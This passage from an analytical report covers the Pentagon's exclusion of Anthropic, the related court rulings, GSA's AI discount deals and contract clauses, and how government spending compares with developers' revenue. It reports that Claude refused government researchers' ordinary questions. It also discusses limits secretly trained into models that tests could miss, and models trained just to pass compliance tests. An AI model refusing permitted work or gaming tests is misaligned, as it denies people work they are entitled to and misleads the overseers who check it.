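According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was almost certainly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff using the commercial version of Claude had questions refused in 2025. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government to fix it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm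 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the court for counting refusals that Anthropic had already resolved. The refusals are weak evidence that Anthropic would withhold functions from the Pentagon, because Anthropic helped to resolve them.

Anthropic accused the Pentagon of changing its argument during the case. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth had abandoned the claim that the company had an "operational veto" over installed models. He now feared that the company would secretly train limits into future models and that military tests might miss them. The fear is reasonable, because no set of tests can cover every request. But the same fear applies to every developer, and Anthropic had announced its limits.

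A legal note on Mondaq warns contractors that ordinary training and safety guardrails can now count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic.

### The dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

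The two courts' readings of the laws did not conflict. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one, Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that it excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Both explanations may be partly right. The rejected term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, while anger at the public dispute better explains why it tried to stop so many other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

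On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance.

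The court had not ruled on the rehearing petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Rehearing petitions usually fail, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California support this one.

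### A supplier's veto or a buyer's punishment

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that armed forces can't depend on a supplier that keeps some control over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects that this kind of control leaves commanders who rely on the supplier facing uncertainty.

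Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. An officer planning a raid still has good reason to avoid a tool whose maker might object.

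Anthropic's best argument is that a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply decline to buy Claude without damaging Anthropic's reputation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

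The Pentagon's argument justifies keeping Claude out of contractors' military products as well as ending its own purchases. If Palantir built Claude into a targeting system, the military would still depend on Anthropic. But the argument can't justify stopping a company that makes boots for the military from using Claude in its own office.

Lin's ruling blocked that wider ban. The surviving designation covers only work on Pentagon contracts, so contractors may still use Claude in unrelated business. Steptoe noted that, as of mid-October, the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply even this exclusion broadly. In practice, the designation is close to an ordinary decision not to buy, although it also carries a damaging label.

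### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but it kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10 and expected to finish by the end of the month.

Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, military users would have been stuck with it. Having several suppliers solves that problem and also leaves each with less power to insist on limits.

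The government made an exception for Mythos, a model Anthropic announced on April 7 for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws. Anthropic probably did most of the work on Mythos before the break, so its release doesn't show how a developer behaves after losing the Pentagon's business. But the government's interest suggests it would overlook its objections to a supplier that had a capability it badly wanted.

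On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms banned battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's account of the dispute lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

### What rivals accepted

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, with some limits. The table compares those limits with the ones Anthropic wanted to keep.

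| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
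| Controls on military use | Trained refusals, but no filter that could block a request | Safety training, and filters that OpenAI operates |

On surveillance, the two companies' terms look similar, although much depends on how the Pentagon interprets "deliberate". The terms differ mainly on weapons. If neither the law nor Pentagon policy required human control over a particular weapon, Anthropic's ban would still apply and OpenAI's limit would not. OpenAI let the government decide whether a weapon needs human control, a decision Anthropic wanted to make itself.

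In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI, a competitor, had just announced a deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic's former customer. But OpenAI's filters may give it more practical control than Anthropic had, because a filter, unlike a contract clause, can stop a request.

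The Pentagon seems to have cared more about getting suppliers to accept that the government decides which lawful uses to allow than about suppliers' technical control over their models. If it had mainly feared that control, OpenAI should have worried it at least as much as Anthropic did.

The other companies' terms are harder to compare because the Pentagon did not publish its contracts with the companies it cleared for classified networks in May. Those companies may have negotiated limits like OpenAI's or none at all.

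### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It said more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

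These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company had a reason to stress the harm. Its estimate of billions also depended on the widest measures staying in force, but Lin blocked them within a month. Anthropic still claims the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported in November. No court has confirmed that amount.

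In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. It added that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these losses are. Less than a month later, investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest stock market debut on record.

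Because of Hegseth's threat, Anthropic had to consider the other business it would lose by refusing the government's request, as well as the government revenue it would gain by agreeing (R). If the threatened loss was at least $2 billion, it was at least ten times the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

Anthropic could also have agreed easily, because the two bans were contract terms that it could remove without retraining Claude. A company that cared only about money would have refused only if it expected agreeing to lose it a lot of commercial business or many of its staff, or if it expected the courts to block the penalty. Anthropic gave a different reason, that abandoning the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Both kinds of reason may have mattered, but Anthropic kept the two bans despite a very large financial threat.

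### Did any developer change its model?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic retrained Claude because of the ultimatum or the exclusion. The Pentagon did influence Anthropic's policy earlier, when the company agreed during the talks to drop most of its remaining restrictions, which it probably wouldn't have offered without the Pentagon's pressure. But the deal collapsed, and a looser policy would have allowed new uses of Claude without giving it new abilities.

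The exclusion of Anthropic may have had little influence on OpenAI's change to its contract. Since January, Hegseth had required every supplier to accept the "any lawful use" clause. On February 24, before he had excluded anyone, he said that other suppliers had raised no objections. He was bargaining at the time and may have exaggerated, but his remark suggests that OpenAI and others would have accepted the clause without the exclusion.

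The Pentagon's disputed request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" also came before the break. If OpenAI agreed to the request then, it can't have been responding to the punishment of Anthropic, which came three weeks later.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. These concerns make companies more likely to avoid public disputes with the Pentagon, but they don't establish that any company changed a model.

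The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives developers a stronger reason to train models to refuse less than Hegseth's ultimatum did. A company could satisfy the ultimatum by accepting a contract clause, but if the ruling stands, the Pentagon can also exclude a company because of refusals trained into its model. The easiest response would be to train a separate military copy that refuses less and leave the commercial model unchanged. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change, because they can't test a model that runs only on classified networks.

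## Discounted AI for civilian agencies

The Pentagon negotiates its AI contracts largely in secret, but civilian departments can buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which publishes its discounts and standard terms. In April 2025 GSA started OneGov, a program that negotiates one deal with each technology company for the whole government. Agencies had often paid different prices for identical software, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

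### The dollar offers

In early August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies can order. Within three weeks all three developers had cut their prices to almost nothing. GSA (2025) announced OpenAI's offer on August 6. It announced Anthropic's, which was open to all three branches of government, on August 12 and Google's on August 21. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year. At that rate an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, compared with $1 under the new offer.

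| Developer | Product | First price | Terms after the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 for a year | 40% off usage |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for a year | Same price until February 28, 2027 |

The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's offer runs for 27 months from October 1, 2026, with no minimum order (GSA, 2026). OpenAI also waived its monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic extended its $1 offer to the end of October and then agreed to a similar deal. Google has twice extended its 47-cent price, most recently in November (FedScoop, *Google again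 extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Far fewer may use them, since OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local governments.

GSA credits the AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each federal employee with access. The September announcement of this figure doesn't explain the calculation. The real saving is probably much smaller, because an agency that would never have bought ChatGPT at $191 per user did not save $190 per user by getting it for almost nothing.

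### USAi and Anthropic's return

Agencies can also try models on USAi, GSA's shared testing platform. It followed GSAi, a chatbot that GSA introduced for its own staff in March 2025 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Putting the same question to several models lets an agency compare suppliers before it commits to one. This gives developers a reason to do well on ordinary office tasks, but their business customers already give them one.

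GSA can also remove a supplier from the platform. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose, President Trump told all agencies to drop the company. In response, GSA said it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff two months earlier, moved to disable it.

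The civilian exclusion didn't last. A federal judge blocked the wider measures in March, and the appeals court ruling against Anthropic in September concerned only Pentagon work. On October 27 GSA announced the 40% discount. According to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), Anthropic said agencies could again buy Claude through the Multiple Award Schedule, and the health department was planning to award a contract for Claude without a competition. It is less clear whether Claude has returned to USAi. There is no public sign that Anthropic changed Claude to win back its civilian customers.

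### Why a company sells at a dollar

A nominal price can be a cheap way to find customers. In a hypothetical case, serving one federal user costs a developer $60 during the promotional year. Once the agency pays a normal price, the developer makes $100 a year in profit on each user who stays. The offer breaks even if 60% of users stay for one paid year, or 30% for two. Employees who never log in cost the developer almost nothing, so it can afford to offer access to everyone.

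Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that the discounted deals tie agencies to one product technically. But she argues in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that they create "behavioral lock-in", because staff build up projects and routines they don't want to move to another product.

Developers also need accreditation before agencies can use their products widely. For cloud services this usually means FedRAMP, a government security review that can take a long time. Several agencies can rely on the same approval, so a company that expects many federal users has more reason to pay for it. Passing the review may also reassure some banks and hospitals. State and local governments can buy under the new agreements too, and OpenAI says its deal extends access to about 23 million people.

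Developers don't get much training data in return. GSA's contract terms bar suppliers from training models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. The Chinese facial-recognition companies, by contrast, seem to have gained a good deal from police video.

### What agencies may lose

Tillipman mainly objects that a $1 price hides later costs. By the time an agency has to pay full price, its staff depend on the product and it has little bargaining power. Federal procurement rules warn against very low entry prices for the same reason. She advised agencies to secure good long-term terms while the discounts lasted and to make sure they could still stop using the product.

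The first renewals partly support her. Two of the three developers switched from a nominal price to charging by use, which the analyst firm Gartner considers hard to predict, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. But the agencies kept some bargaining power, because they got large discounts without promising to buy anything and could still get Gemini for 47 cents. Their position may be weaker at the end of 2028, when OpenAI's discount runs out and staff have had another two years to get used to the tools.

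Nominal prices can also be unfair to competitors. A startup that depends on its sales can't match a price that a richer company subsidises, so an agency may never try the startup's product, even if it is better for a particular job. GSA's direct deals may also bypass the resellers that install and adapt software for agencies, although GSA says it still needs their services. However, nominal prices let agencies find out cheaply whether a tool is useful. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, a NASA procurement official said OneGov had been tremendous for proving value.

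### Why the money steers so little

If all 120 orders had been for $1 products, they would have brought in about $120, and no developer would retrain a model for that. The developers wanted later sales, which could be substantial. If agencies paid the old ChatGPT price for 3.5 million employees, they would spend about $670 million a year, split among several suppliers.

Even that money would mostly reward developers for making a product that staff use often. An agency pays the same price per token whether or not a model admits it is unsure. The obvious way to win more federal business is to build a better general office assistant, which developers are already doing for companies. The future revenue may therefore be large, but little of it is extra revenue (R) for making a change the government wants.

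A written condition applies to every token an agency buys. A supplier that fails to meet it can lose all its sales under the contract, including those it hopes to make in later years, and the government can impose the condition without paying more.

### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' finances, issued memorandum M-26-04 to implement it.

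The memorandum is milder than the order's title suggests. It doesn't ban any model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary. Suppliers instead have to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified their models. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to rewrite their procurement policies. National security systems are exempt, as are models under free open-source licences and models that a contractor uses only incidentally. (The Pentagon has since written its own rules under the same order.)

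A duty to disclose can change a product indirectly. For example, a developer might delete an instruction telling its model how to handle a political subject if it didn't want a federal official to read that instruction. But a developer that already publishes a system card, which describes how it built and tested a model, may be able to submit much of the same material.

OMB declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) explains that this phrase could expose suppliers to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that bill it falsely. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to promise more neutrality than they can deliver.

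### Three versions of a contract clause

GSA went further in March 2026 with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It appeared a week after GSA said it was removing Anthropic from its purchasing lists, and some of it resembled the Pentagon's demands on the company. The clause would give the government a licence to use each AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would bar the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply with this ban.

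Suppliers could have met part of this demand by loosening filters or rewriting the instructions in a government version. Refusals learned in training were harder to deal with. The clause seemed to forbid them if they reflected company policy, but GSA had said it would not require the retraining that might remove them.

The draft also let GSA check compliance by running its own automated tests, at any time, on the system its staff actually used. GSA could keep the questions secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass the test. But GSA had no duty to share the results, so a developer might not learn about faults it needed to fix.

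GSA published a narrower version of the clause in June and received more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the clause because it would hold platform companies responsible for models they don't control. NVIDIA objected that the clause would shut out open models, whose publishers may have no dealings with the government. A coalition of contractors said its members couldn't guarantee the neutrality of models made by others.

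GSA issued the final clause on September 28 as a "class deviation", a policy it can apply without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final wording with the June draft. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) says the June draft still contained the ban on refusals.

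| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and neutrality | Commercial efforts to make the model truthful and nonpartisan | A duty to ensure both, with a ban on adding partisan bias through training or instructions | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Banned | Banned | No ban reported |
| Cost of removing a failed system | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier's share capped | Supplier's share capped at 25% of the order |

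FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the final clause in detail without mentioning a ban on refusals, which suggests that GSA dropped the ban. The clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements, so a developer can't assume that its ordinary usage policy will apply.

GSA also kept its right to test models, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias. But she said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Suppliers don't know either, and may steer their models away from whatever they think the current administration dislikes. They must also show officials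 on request how they test against the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has deleted the list of principles from the clause.

Other parts of the clause are more clearly useful for safety. Models must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, and suppliers must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. A system that works through several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, which officials can read in an audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A company selling AI agents may have to build that feature, and a small buyer can win this kind of request because it is easy to meet. Many businesses probably want audit trails too, so some developers would have built them anyway.

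### Has any developer changed a model?

There is no public evidence yet that a developer has retrained a model because of the order, the memorandum or the clause. The clause is only weeks old, and developers already had commercial reasons to make their models more accurate. Most of them could also claim that their existing training meets the "reasonable efforts" standard.

Suppliers have changed the clause, but its effect on their models is less clear. After two rounds of comments, GSA replaced a strict duty of neutrality with one that requires little new work. Energy Star's designers similarly set a limit that manufacturers could easily meet. GSA also loosened the ownership terms. The March draft gave the government exclusive use of any model customised for it, so a developer could not have recovered its costs by selling the improvements elsewhere. The final clause lets suppliers keep "general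 capability gains" that don't draw on or reveal government data, which makes it more worthwhile for them to adapt a model.

If a developer responds to the neutrality rules by changing only its government version, civilian staff could detect the change by asking that version and the commercial one the same political questions.

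## Government spending compared with developers' revenue

Most government spending on AI never reaches the companies that train frontier models. Working out how much does requires distinguishing four quantities, because the largest can be thousands of times the smallest.

### From a budget request to a payment

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | What the Pentagon asks Congress for | $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026 |
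| Contract ceiling | The most the Pentagon may spend under a contract | $200 million for each of four developers |
| Money committed | What the Pentagon has promised to spend | About $2.0 million to OpenAI by the end of March 2026 |
| Money paid | What the company has received | No more than the money committed |

The budget figure comes from *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It equals about 1.3% of the Pentagon's $1 trillion budget for that year. The request covers "autonomy and autonomous systems", which includes remotely operated drones and weapons, so it covers a lot of hardware as well as AI. The Air Force alone expects to spend $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029, or about $1.8 billion a year, on drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. The request also leaves out some AI, such as software that predicts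 when equipment will need repair.

If the Pentagon spent the full $800 million allowed under the four agreements over two years, it would pay $400 million a year, or 3% of the autonomy request.

But a contract's ceiling is a poor guide to spending. In 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The work did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril, a weapons company. Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programs for autonomous systems and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion, but their examples mix the headset ceiling with spending plans and money Congress has already approved, so the total doesn't show what any company has received.

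The commitments to frontier developers look much smaller. If the Pentagon committed as much to each of the other three developers as HigherGov showed for OpenAI, the total for all four would be about $8 million. The true figure may be higher, because public records can lag and the Pentagon did not give prices for its later agreements on classified networks.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue is the easiest to examine because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the company amended its prospectus in November to add third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus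 but not of the interim ones, so the 2025 figure is the most reliable.

A $200 million ceiling over two years allows an average of at most $100 million a year. The table compares that sum with Anthropic's revenue, scaled up to a full year where necessary. The figure for early 2025 comes from The Indian Express (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Annual rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
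| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $32.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 0.15% |

Anthropic took about 16 days to bring in $100 million in revenue when it won its award in July 2025, but only about 13 hours by the third quarter of 2026. (The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic by then, so the last two rows show what the contract could have been worth.) The award may therefore have influenced plans Anthropic made in 2025, but the same offer a year later would have had far less influence.

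A customer paying $100 million a year would still have been one of Anthropic's larger accounts. In the 12 months to September 2026, about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Pentagon committed about $1 million a year to OpenAI, which would barely have placed a customer among those 1,900.

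Anthropic's biggest customers each spend far more on its products than the Pentagon does. Muppidi and Hirsch, two New York Times reporters, noted that five unnamed customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. If money were all that mattered, a request from one of those five would be much more likely to change Claude than one from the Pentagon.

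Anthropic doesn't need the Pentagon's money either. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It earned more than $1 billion in interest on this money in six months, at least twenty times what the Pentagon would have paid over the same period at the contract's ceiling.

Anthropic said in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that contracts with government agencies accounted for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, the last full year, all agencies together paid it less than $46 million, so the Pentagon can't have been paying it anything close to $100 million a year.

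### OpenAI, xAI and Google

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but has not published audited accounts. A payment of $100 million a year would exceed 1% of its annual revenue only if that revenue were below $10 billion, which is very unlikely for a company that competes with Anthropic for the same customers.

xAI's revenue is harder to isolate because the company is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX's AI division brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). At that rate, $100 million a year would be 0.3% of the division's revenue. These are quarterly results, which companies don't normally have audited.

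The division earns its money mainly by renting data-centre capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, rather than from xAI's model, Grok (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). It also includes the social network X. The newly acquired coding company Cursor contributed to growth as well (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). The Pentagon's possible share of Grok's revenue is therefore larger than 0.3%, perhaps much larger. SpaceX did not identify its AI customers' industries, so the government's share can't be calculated from its results.

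Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns several times as much as Anthropic, so a $100 million contract would be an even smaller part of its revenue.

### The inequality with real numbers

A developer that thinks only of money adapts its model when R + S > C + L. Suppose Anthropic could have earned the full $100 million a year (R) in the third quarter of 2026 by changing the Claude model that everyone uses, and that the change cost nothing (C) and had no spillovers (S). It would still have lost money if the change drove away more than 0.15% of its commercial sales (L). Losing eleven customers who each spent $10 million a year would have been enough. (This treats all revenue as equally profitable.)

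Commercial customers can also cut their spending quickly. The Indian Express reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can spend less without breaking a contract. The Pentagon's direct payments are therefore too small to buy a change that even a few large businesses would dislike.

A separate government version protects commercial sales, so the cost of adapting matters more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. If moving one employee to government work lost the company that much business, $100 million a year would justify moving about 15 people, while at the same rate the $1 million a year committed to OpenAI wouldn't justify moving one.

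This calculation probably overstates the cost, since Anthropic would keep selling its existing models if a few engineers changed jobs. Fifteen people could also do a lot of useful tailoring, such as training a copy of Claude to handle intelligence documents better. But a project that needed hundreds of researchers would have to recover its cost in some other way.

Anthropic seems prepared to give up much larger sums to enforce its rules. It estimates that customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than twenty times what the Pentagon would have paid in nine months at the ceiling. Anthropic expects the percentage to fall as it enforces the rules more strictly. A company willing to lose that much business is unlikely to abandon a rule for the Pentagon's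 direct payments.

### Secret and indirect sales

Official figures could understate what developers earn from the government. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may classify some or all of their AI spending. The armed forces' lists of AI projects are also secret, although unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

But a company has to include revenue from secret sales in its accounts. Unless Anthropic used an unusually narrow definition of government contracts, its figure of less than 1% includes classified ones. Large hidden payments to Anthropic are therefore unlikely. OpenAI's and xAI's published figures don't allow the same check.

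Indirect sales are a more serious gap. When an agency uses Claude through Amazon's cloud or Palantir's software, it pays Amazon or Palantir, which then pays Anthropic. Anthropic may not count that money as coming from a government contract. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but it is for building and maintaining computing infrastructure, so little of the money is likely to pay for the use of frontier models.

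Palantir's Maven system, which used Claude until the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, gives an idea of how much developers might earn from indirect sales. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Maven through 2029. If model developers received a tenth of that (a share assumed for illustration), they would split nearly $130 million over several years. Indirect sales might double the government's share of Anthropic's revenue, but the share would still be below 2%.

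### Prestige and official goodwill

A government contract might help a developer win other customers, and Anthropic's founders seem to value the association. In the letter that opens the prospectus, they mention work for federal, state and allied governments in areas ranging from child services to intelligence collection, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). They evidently thought investors would care about this work even though it brings in very little revenue.

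Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon's approval. The Pentagon excluded the company in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about $4.7 billion, and two quarters later its quarterly revenue had more than tripled. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September. Anthropic might have grown faster with the Pentagon's endorsement, but it didn't need it to sell to businesses.

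Developers also have reason to stay on good terms with officials who can regulate them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic was earning about $127 million a day from all its products at the time. An order that stopped all its sales for one day would have cost it more than a year's payments under the Pentagon contract, even at the contract's maximum value.

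David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this kind of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. The article raised the possibility that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. If so, the government can influence developers far more than its purchases suggest.

But that influence comes from regulation, not procurement. The Commerce Department could have issued the same order if no agency had ever bought Claude. Regulatory goodwill would add to procurement's influence only if officials were more lenient with cooperative suppliers, and there is little evidence that they are. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating companies across the AI industry, not just the one that defied the Pentagon.

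### The threat of exclusion

The government may have more influence as a buyer than its share of developers' revenue suggests. The best reason to think so is that a developer it excludes could lose more than the government's own business. Anthropic told a court that it could lose far more from the Pentagon's ban than its agreement with the Pentagon was worth. It also warned investors in its draft prospectus of possible "material revenue losses".

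Anthropic's later growth suggests that the ban did not cripple its commercial business. However, a judge blocked the broadest measures within a month, and a ban that stayed in force and covered everything contractors did could have been much more damaging.

The threat did not change Anthropic's position, but it might work better on a company with more government business. SpaceX warned in its IPO filing that good relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, Mint reported. SpaceX launches government missions, so a dispute over Grok could endanger contracts unrelated to AI. Google has a place on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. If asked to change a model, either company has to consider everything the government buys from it, not just what the Pentagon pays for the model.

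There is no public evidence that SpaceX or Google has changed a model for this reason. But Anthropic's refusal is a poor guide to what those two companies would do under pressure, because Anthropic earned little directly from the government.

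## Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI

The Pentagon pays frontier developers little directly but pays defense integrators a great deal. Palantir makes software for combining and analysing data, Anduril makes drones and the software that controls them, and Scale AI began by labelling data for companies that train AI. If integrators do the military-specific work, the armed forces can get much more capable AI systems while the models inside them stay close to the versions businesses use.

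Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that Palantir doesn't make AI models, and that its business is deploying them safely for specific uses. This view suits Palantir, because a customer who thinks models are interchangeable has more reason to pay for the software around them.

### Inside Maven

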